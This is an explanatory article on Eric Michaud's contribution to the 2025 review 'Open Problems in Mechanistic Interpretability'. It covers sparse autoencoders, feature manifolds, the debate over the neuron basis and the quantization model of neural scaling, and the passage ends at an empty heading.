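# Eric J. Michaud and "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025)

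## What is the review, and what did Michaud contribute to it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal mechanisms produce its outputs and let it generalise to inputs it was not trained on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which number in the billions in a large language model. Developers write the training procedure that sets these parameters, but nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and people almost never know what it is. Researchers in this field try to recover it from the trained network.

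*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews what the field cannot yet do. Eric J. Michaud, then a physics PhD student at MIT, is one of its 29 authors. He had studied mathematics at Berkeley, where he also worked on AI safety and with radio astronomers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The title of his doctoral thesis, *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*, also describes the longest-standing problem in the review.

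Mechanistic interpretability differs from two older approaches. In one, researchers build models that people can read by design, such as decision trees. In the other, they try to explain a single decision by an existing large model, for instance by measuring how much each part of an image contributed to the label. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model solves whole classes of problems, such as doing addition or telling one language from another. Sharkey and colleagues trace this interest to a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation across many inputs. If a network used a separate computation for every input, there would be little general mechanism to find.

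"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely.

One of their examples shows why such knowledge is hard to guess from outside. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve. The network learned to treat each number as an angle and to work with sines and cosines, using the identity

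cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

in which w sets how far round the circle each step goes. Going round the circle takes care of the "modular" part without any subtraction. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, by looking inside. Image models hold similar surprises: they have recognised elephants by the texture of the hide more than by the shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

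### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension per number, called activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature, but a common working assumption is that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activations extend further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

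A toy layer with only two activations might represent "this text is in French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A researcher can read the feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. The activations (3, 4) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading, while (4, −3) give 0. Neither activation alone shows whether the text is French, and the first is higher for the text that is not. A researcher can also test the claim by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, which should push the output towards French if the network uses this direction.

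A layer with two activations can represent only two features without interference, by giving them directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. Suppose the layer represents three features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings recovers the right answer. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule still identifies the correct pair, but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out, and the information is lost because the activations are (0, 0).

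Superposition therefore works if few features are active at once, which is reasonable to expect of language because most sentences cover only a few topics. It also works much better in large layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the hypothesis is right, taking a network apart into its architectural components will fail. These components include single neurons, whole layers, and attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Sharkey and colleagues call this the naive approach, and hold that networks do not naturally divide into these parts. In the toy layer, for example, each of the two neurons helps represent at least two of the three features.

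A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding the directions without knowing them in advance. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero:

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b hold learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

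x̂ = Df + c.

The columns of D are the dictionary. Each is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f gives the amount of that direction to add; the vector c is a learned offset. One entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its varying strength, is a latent. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true and the rebuilt activations. The other is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every bit of activity in the list, and the researcher picks λ to set how heavy the charge is. (Training holds the columns of D to a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and stretching the columns to match.)

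The penalty matters because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can reconstruct the same activations in many ways. In the toy layer, the activations (1, 0) equal one unit of the first direction. They also equal two units of the first plus one unit of each of the others, because one unit of all three directions sums to zero. Both combinations have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. Researchers hope that the latents in the lowest-penalty description match the features the network uses, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and a latent may not match any real feature.

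Features are at most the variables of the network's algorithm. Circuits carry out the steps that connect them. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together perform one task. In the clock example, the circuit includes the parts that turn numbers into sines and cosines, the parts that multiply them, and the parts that read off the sum.

### What the review asks of the field

Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems into methods, applications and what they call socio-technical problems. The section on methods centers on two possible starting points. A researcher can begin with the network's parts and ask what each one does, or begin with a human concept and look for the part that represents it.

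Reverse engineering starts with the network's parts and has three steps. The first is decomposition, which means splitting the network into simpler parts that can be studied one at a time, for example with sparse autoencoders. The second is description, which means forming a hypothesis about what each part does. A researcher may look for what the inputs that most activate a latent have in common, or change the latent's value and observe the effects downstream. These methods provide different kinds of evidence, since a latent that responds to French text need not make the network write French. The third step is validation, which means testing whether the description predicts what the part will do on new inputs and whether it is useful in a practical task. Researchers can also test their methods on shared benchmarks and on "model organisms", which are networks that serve as well-studied test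 cases.

When a description fails its test, the researcher must improve either the description or the decomposition, but the failure alone does not show which. A latent that no neat description fits may represent something people have no word for, or it may combine arbitrary parts of several features. Much of the field's difficulty is in telling these cases apart, and the review lists the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods among its open problems.

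Researchers who start with a concept usually use probing. To look for "French", a researcher gathers texts in French and in other languages, records the network's activations on each, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information. Probing takes less work than taking the whole network apart, but it depends on well-chosen examples. If all the French texts are recipes, the probe may detect cooking rather than French. Because a probe finds correlations, it may also pick up information that is present in the activations but plays no part in producing the output. And it can find only what somebody thought to look for, and hardly anyone would have thought to look for sines and cosines in a network that does modular addition. Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering largely because networks may use concepts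 unfamiliar to people.

Some problems apply to both approaches, including how to turn circuit discovery from a craft into a standard procedure and how much of the work can be automated.

The review discusses the applications that motivate this research. These include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing their behaviour by editing their internals, predicting what they will do in new situations or which abilities they will gain in further training, and improving training and inference. Another is "microscope AI", which means learning new facts about the world by studying what a successful model has represented. For example, a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-made tool presumably contains knowledge about proteins that biologists lack. The review also considers how much the methods would have to improve for each application. Monitoring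 might need only a reliable warning sign, whereas a guarantee about behaviour on all inputs would require a far more complete account of the model.

The socio-technical part covers how technical progress could become useful to AI policy and governance, and the field's social and philosophical difficulties.

### Who wrote it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a review that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote for Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation that commissioned and funded it. Its authors announced it as Apollo's synthesis of the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The review appeared online in January 2025, and Sharkey and colleagues published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September.

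According to the author contributions statement in the January version, Lee Sharkey managed the project and Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing and the final writing. Both were at Apollo, as were four of the other authors. All the authors, including Michaud, gave feedback and helped with the initial writing and editing of "various sections", which the statement does not name. The same version includes a disclaimer that its perspectives "do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author" or of their institutions.

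Michaud put his name to the whole review and helped draft or edit some part of it, but no section can be attributed to him, and no sentence can safely be quoted as his opinion.

His research has left clearer traces. Sharkey and colleagues cite two papers of which he is the first author:

- *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that networks acquire their abilities in discrete pieces, which Michaud calls quanta. The review cites it on predicting the capabilities that arise in training, and again on the order in which capabilities emerge.
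- A 2024 paper by Michaud and colleagues on program synthesis, which turns small trained networks into ordinary computer code, comes up in connection with verification, that is, with proving in advance how a system will behave.

Michaud co-authored at least three more papers in the reference list. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) studied features that need more than one dimension and so cannot be represented by a single direction. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of sparse autoencoder latents. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) surveyed the limits of training AI systems on human feedback, a topic more about AI safety than interpretability.

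These citations are weak evidence of which passages Michaud wrote, because each of the five papers has another co-author who also co-wrote the review: Max Tegmark for the quantization, program-synthesis and multi-dimensional feature papers, David Bau for the work on circuits, and Casper for the survey. Any of them could have supplied the reference, as could a colleague who knew the literature. The citations do show that Michaud's work bears on several of the review's problems, from the shape of features to the prediction of new abilities.

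In an April 2026 note, Michaud cites the review where he asks whether a network has a "right" decomposition at all. The review frames the question slightly differently, as how best to "carve a neural network at its joints", which assumes that the network has natural divisions.

Researchers have since proposed more candidate decompositions. Sharkey has moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, where Clive-Griffin, Bussmann and colleagues (2026), including Sharkey, split up a language model's parameters instead of its activations. Goodfire's reason is that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Neurons, latents and pieces of parameters are three ways to divide the same network. If a right decomposition exists, these methods should begin to agree as they improve, or all but one should turn out to be mistaken. If none exists, the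 choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to do with the parts, and one that works well for monitoring a model may work poorly for predicting what it will learn next.

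## Why do sparse autoencoders not yet reveal a network's true parts?

Sharkey and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders at greater length than any other method of decomposition, much of it critically. They object that autoencoders lose information, that the latents depend on the researcher's choices, and that a list of latents shows neither how features are arranged in activation space nor how the network computes anything.

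### Lost performance and unstable latents

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations from a few latents, so researchers can measure what it misses by running the network on the rebuilt activations. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually did at least this much damage, and sometimes left a model no better than one trained with 1% of the compute. These losses in performance came from inserting one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several autoencoders.

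In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) mention two possible reasons why autoencoders miss so much. Activations may contain an enormous number of very rare features, in which case a larger dictionary should help. Or autoencoders may be based on wrong assumptions about how networks represent things, in which case a larger dictionary may not help.

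A larger dictionary can also split one latent from a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for French text might be replaced by one for French recipes and another for French news. Researchers can't tell from the training objective which dictionary has the right level of detail.

Feature absorption is a related problem caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions, and both features have strength 1 when the word is "short". If an autoencoder has one latent for each feature, the penalty on this word is 2λ. If the second latent's direction instead tilts halfway towards the first, that latent alone can reconstruct the activations equally well, at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. But the "starts with S" latent is now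 inactive on "short", and a researcher who relies on it will miss this exception because no description of the latent would suggest it.

### Days and months in circles

Michaud has most closely studied the assumption that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions.

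They first needed to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes makes it either separable or a mixture. In a separable feature, the two coordinates are statistically independent. They give latitude and longitude as an example. A mixture consists of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, so each can have its own direction. Points spread around a circle are neither separable nor a mixture, because however the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values, and no straight line contains most of the points. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the team scored how close each feature comes to being separable or a mixture.

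Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In the small language model GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues could not say whether the other high-scoring groups held features they had failed to interpret, or why they had found so few clear cases.

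A circle in the activations might play no part in the output. To test this, the team gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so the circles alone are not enough to do this arithmetic.

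The team then moved activations along the circles in the two larger models. They trained a probe to map the activations for day number d to the angle 2πd/7, which let them take a question about Monday and move its position on the circle to Thursday's. They also set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions, in case it also encoded the day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. When they tried positions all over the plane, including ones the model would never produce, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

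Engels and colleagues therefore revised the superposition hypothesis. In their version, activations are still a sum of sparse features, but each feature can occupy a small subspace of several dimensions that is nearly perpendicular to the others. Under this hypothesis, a sparse autoencoder can rebuild the weekday circle, but it will use a group of latents, none of which is the feature by itself.

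They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), who thank Michaud for his comments, cast doubt on this reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When they pushed the activations halfway to the next day and asked when a train would leave, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

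Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This weakens the case that the feature is continuous more than the case that it is two-dimensional, because the definition of irreducibility does not require the points to fill the circle. If they are right, an autoencoder dictionary with one latent per day is a reasonable description. Weekdays may be a special case, though, because there are only seven of them, and the team left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

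In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line along a curve that winds through several dimensions. A short straight line would place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each count would take up too much space. Attention heads twist the curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line's width. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into latents, each active over one range of counts. A researcher could describe every latent correctly and still miss how the model compares the count with the width.

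### How common features could use up a dictionary

A curve or surface of this kind is called a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries would still find rarer features, as hoped, if some features are manifolds.

A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, the best dictionary of N latents would represent the N most common features, and each new latent would represent one more. But a feature that forms a manifold can use many latents. When the team trained small autoencoders on points around a circle, the autoencoders "tiled" it, with each latent covering a shorter arc as more were added, and adding latents kept improving the result until there were dozens. Training might therefore add another latent to a common manifold instead of a first latent for a rare one.

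The team adapted a model by Ari Brill, who had used it to study how neural networks divide their capacity between parts of the data. Number the manifolds from most to least common. Manifold i occurs with a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+a), so a larger a makes rare manifolds rarer still. If it has nᵢ latents, its error, including the sparsity penalty, falls as nᵢ^−b. (The paper writes α and β for a and b, and both are positive.) Training has to minimise

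p₁n₁^−b + p₂n₂^−b + p₃n₃^−b + …

while the numbers of latents add up to N.

At the best division, moving a latent from one manifold to another cannot help, so an extra latent must be worth the same everywhere. On manifold i, its value is roughly b·pᵢ·nᵢ^−(1+b). Setting this equal for every i gives

nᵢ = K·i^−g, with g = (1+a)/(1+b),

where K depends on the size of the dictionary. The autoencoder has found a manifold if the formula gives it at least about one latent. If D is the number found, the last one satisfies K·D^−g = 1, so K = D^g. Adding up all the latents gives

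N = K(1 + 2^−g + 3^−g + … + D^−g).

The outcome depends on whether g is above or below 1.

- If a is less than b, then g is less than 1 and the sum in brackets grows roughly as D^(1−g). Multiplying by K = D^g leaves N proportional to D. A dictionary twice as large finds twice as many manifolds.
- If a is greater than b, then g is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number, however many terms it has. K is then proportional to N, and D grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)).

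With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so a dictionary with 1,000 times as many latents finds only about 178 times as many manifolds. The most common manifold takes about 28% of all the latents in a large dictionary, and the ten most common take about 62%. The autoencoder's total error still falls as a smooth power law, N^−b instead of N^−a, so a researcher who watched only the error might not notice anything wrong.

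A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features when b was much smaller than a.

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The paper acknowledges that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions. Nobody knows a or b for a real network, which is the larger difficulty.

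To estimate b, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the error was still falling at 10,000 latents, with b at roughly 0.05. To estimate a, they looked at how often the latents of published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 are active. Sorted from most to least common, the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which the paper infers that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the exponent in the model is 1 + a, so a would be negative, and the model requires it to be positive. A more speculative estimate of a, from the rate at which language models improve with size, gives 0.07 or 0.34. Both are above the b of roughly 0.05 for hollow spheres, which would put the spheres in the bad regime.

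Michaud guesses that real autoencoders avoid this problem. The paper's best argument is that real features vary in strength, so their points fill a thick shell or a cone instead of a thin surface. When the team let the radius of the artificial manifolds vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling and used about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Further latents brought almost no improvement. The team also searched real dictionaries for the groups of nearly parallel latents that tiling should produce. They found few in Gemma 2 and more in InceptionV1, an image model, but those in InceptionV1 could be duplicates. The team leaves the question open and is also unsure what happens when a manifold ripples through many dimensions, as the character-count manifold seems to.

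In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to see how they handle manifolds. Rebuilding concepts such as temperature, colour and the year took far more latents than the concepts have dimensions. Many of the latents for the year were active on years ending in one particular digit, while others covered a decade. The team calls this overlap "dilution". Michaud's artificial examples used only two latents per dimension, but dilution doesn't refute his guess, because a manifold can take up more latents than it needs and still stop taking up new ones at some point. Nobody has yet measured how the number of latents per manifold grows with the size of the dictionary.

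Bhalla and colleagues suggest studying groups of latents after training. Grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the known manifolds. Grouping them by which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other worked better, and also revealed a previously unknown manifold for how imprecise a scientific measurement is. They describe this as a workaround until researchers have tools for finding geometric objects directly.

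### From activations to mechanisms

Even a perfect map of the manifolds would not answer the review's last objection, because activations are only the results of a computation. The weekday circle, for example, doesn't show how a model calculates with weekdays. Small networks trained only on modular addition add by rotating around a circle, so one would expect a language model with a circle of months to count months the same way.

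*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February. The team copied the relevant part of the activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave the sum from the month question, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. It often had the right sum even when it got the month wrong. The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

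The earlier experiments on the circle still hold, since they changed which day the model started from, but they did not show how the model gets from that day to the answer. Even if a sparse autoencoder described the months perfectly, the researcher could still misunderstand the algorithm.

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this by splitting up the network's weights, the learned numbers that carry out the computation. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, including Sharkey, proposed a version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The method recovered the mechanisms of small networks where the researchers already knew them, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

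Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. A second small network estimates which pieces matter for a given input, and training turns the rest down by random amounts. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong. These tests were also on small networks, but a 2026 study by Clive-Griffin and colleagues applied the method to a language model. The method still depends on a preference for few, simple pieces, which, like the sparsity penalty, is an assumption about how networks work.

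### The case for going back to neurons

All these methods start from the premise, which the review shares, that a network's own neurons are the wrong units. The usual reason, which Anthropic (2023) gave when it introduced sparse autoencoders for a small language model, is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

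Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish this view but now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many of the jobs that seem unrelated developed from an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

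The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Some researchers were unimpressed. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

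Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its loss, the average error of its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Simulating a neuron from its description undid 73% of the damage from removing it. The team concedes that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

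The small share of active neurons may be specific to that model, which uses only some of its parts on each word. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep if their loss could rise by the same 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model, which uses all its parts on every word, had to keep 21.5% of its neurons. The smallest had to keep 37.9%, but that was only about a twentieth as many neurons. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

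In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because superposition works only if features that share neurons are seldom active together, so it also predicts that a neuron will rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

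The two camps may partly be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons, which do the processing within a layer. Superposition there would cause too much interference for the neurons to compute reliably, while the residual stream has much more to store. Linsefors adds that the 2026 parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

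The addition neurons in Llama are a fairly good example of this. Each of the 28 neurons belongs to a cluster that computes one repeating pattern in the sum, such as its last digit, and writes the result to a circle in the residual stream. A researcher could find these neurons without an autoencoder, but would need the circles to understand what the neurons do.

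## Do networks learn in discrete pieces, and could that predict new abilities?

The methods in the previous section analyze networks that have finished training. Sharkey and colleagues also want to predict which capabilities a model will gain during training. Developers can already predict a model's average performance, because its loss falls along a power law, called a scaling law, as its size, data or training time grows. But they can't use this law to predict when a model will start to add large numbers or write working code, and some abilities have seemed to emerge suddenly at a certain size.

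Sharkey and colleagues write that models may learn new capabilities in a "somewhat discrete" fashion, and cite Michaud's quantization model. They also mention induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction heads form around the time the model gets better at learning from its prompt. In the long term, they hope to connect small mechanisms like these to the overall course of training.

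### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a smooth scaling law is the average of many sudden gains. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as adding numbers or recalling a particular fact. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not. Some quanta help with prediction more often than others, and a well-trained network should learn the most frequently used ones first.

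They also assume that the use frequencies follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, from most to least used, its use frequency is

pₖ = k^−(1+a) / Z,

where a is positive and Z makes the frequencies add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount. After a network has learned n quanta, its reducible loss, the part that further learning could remove, is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

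pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + … ≈ n^−a / (aZ).

With a = 0.5, about 7.6% of the reducible loss remains after 100 quanta and 3.8% after 400. Each new quantum causes a jump, but the jumps are so small and numerous that the average looks smooth.

Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws for parameters and data.

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to N. Its reducible loss is then proportional to N^−a.
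- If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, then with D examples it can learn every quantum whose use frequency is above some multiple of 1/D. The number of quanta it learns grows as D^(1/(1+a)), so its reducible loss is proportional to D^−(a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.5, the exponents are 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data, so halving the reducible loss takes 4 times the parameters or 8 times the data. Either way, the network must learn 4 times as many quanta. The last quantum it learns is then 8 times rarer, so it takes 8 times the data to include enough examples of it.

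Michaud and colleagues also point out that, under their model, if researchers could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, they could estimate when a network will learn it. With a = 0.5, a skill that is ten times rarer should need ten times the data, or about 4.6 times the parameters.

These forecasts depend on the assumption that frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns quanta. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) also take into account how difficult a quantum is to learn, given what the network has already learned.

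### Tasks made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task built from separate skills. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own three task bits, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which three bits matter for each subtask. Some subtasks appear more often than others, following a power law with a = 0.4.

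They trained networks with 10 to 500 neurons in a single hidden layer and varied the training data from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the model predicts. On an individual subtask, though, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

The experiment shows that scaling laws can arise this way, but parity is an unusually favourable case. A network that uses only two of the three bits can't do better than chance, so it has little room to improve gradually. Most language skills probably allow partial success.

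Minniti and colleagues found the same pattern with 64 parity tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical drop on one task. They also built tasks that combine two parities, where the answer is 1 unless both parities are 1. A network that has learned to compute only one of the parities can determine the answer half the time, when that parity is 0. On one of these tasks, the loss paused near half a bit before dropping again. The loss on a task that depends on many skills could therefore fall in so many small steps that the curve looks smooth.

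### Looking for quanta in language models

To study real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters.

The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, the team calls a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, as some inherited diseases depend on a single gene, and polygenic if predicting it depends on many. They suggest that most tokens are polygenic.

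Gradual improvement is consistent with the quantization model but is weak evidence for it, because one would expect the same if models learned nothing in discrete pieces. The sharp drops aren't decisive either, because among 10 million curves, each with only a few model sizes, some would look abrupt by chance.

The team then tried to find the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens, they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter affects the loss on that token. Two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so the team grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients. The method takes a lot of computation, and they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, using tokens that the model already predicted with a probability of at least about 90%.

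Many of the 400 clusters contained a recognisable skill. In one, the model continued sequences of numbers, although the next number varied. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason. Some had no clear theme. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes this as a practical difficulty, because researchers have to discover quanta after training and the results often don't match interpretable skills.

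If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the use frequencies. The team measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, so cluster sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but it would also be consistent with any scaling exponent between about 0.04 and 0.44.

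Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that 0.083 is too low, because the fit left out the irreducible loss, which no amount of learning can remove. Including it nearly doubles the exponent, which brings the expected cluster exponent closer to 1.24, but the measurement is too imprecise for the improvement to mean much.

### Are the jumps real?

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden new abilities are an artefact of how researchers measure them. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and three increasingly large models have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of getting each token right. Their chances of getting the whole answer right are about 0.1%, 3% and 35%. On a graph of correct answers, the largest model would seem to have suddenly acquired the ability, even though each model was only somewhat better than the last.

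This objection does not apply directly to Michaud's per-token curves, because the loss falls whenever the model gives the right token a higher probability. Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual, as it did in the parity task. But Michaud and colleagues accept that language models usually seem to improve gradually, and that a smooth process may explain this more simply than many hidden quanta.

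The sharp drops could also be noise. The 2023 paper used one training run for each model size, and the team suggested repeating the experiment with different random seeds, which change the network's starting parameters. In a January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud discusses the objection that sharp drops can disappear with other seeds. If they do, a single drop is weak evidence that models acquire a particular skill at a particular size.

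Learning could still be discrete within each run. A network with little spare capacity might learn a rare quantum with one random seed and miss it with another. In the parity task, the starting parameters seemed to influence which subtasks a network learned. Averaging over seeds would then give a smooth curve even if every run had jumps, so researchers would need to follow individual runs and see whether the same jumps recur at different times. Even a jump that recurs may not correspond to one quantum because, as Minniti and colleagues note, a sudden improvement on a task may come from one reusable computation or from several that the network acquires together.

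### Do the exponents fit?

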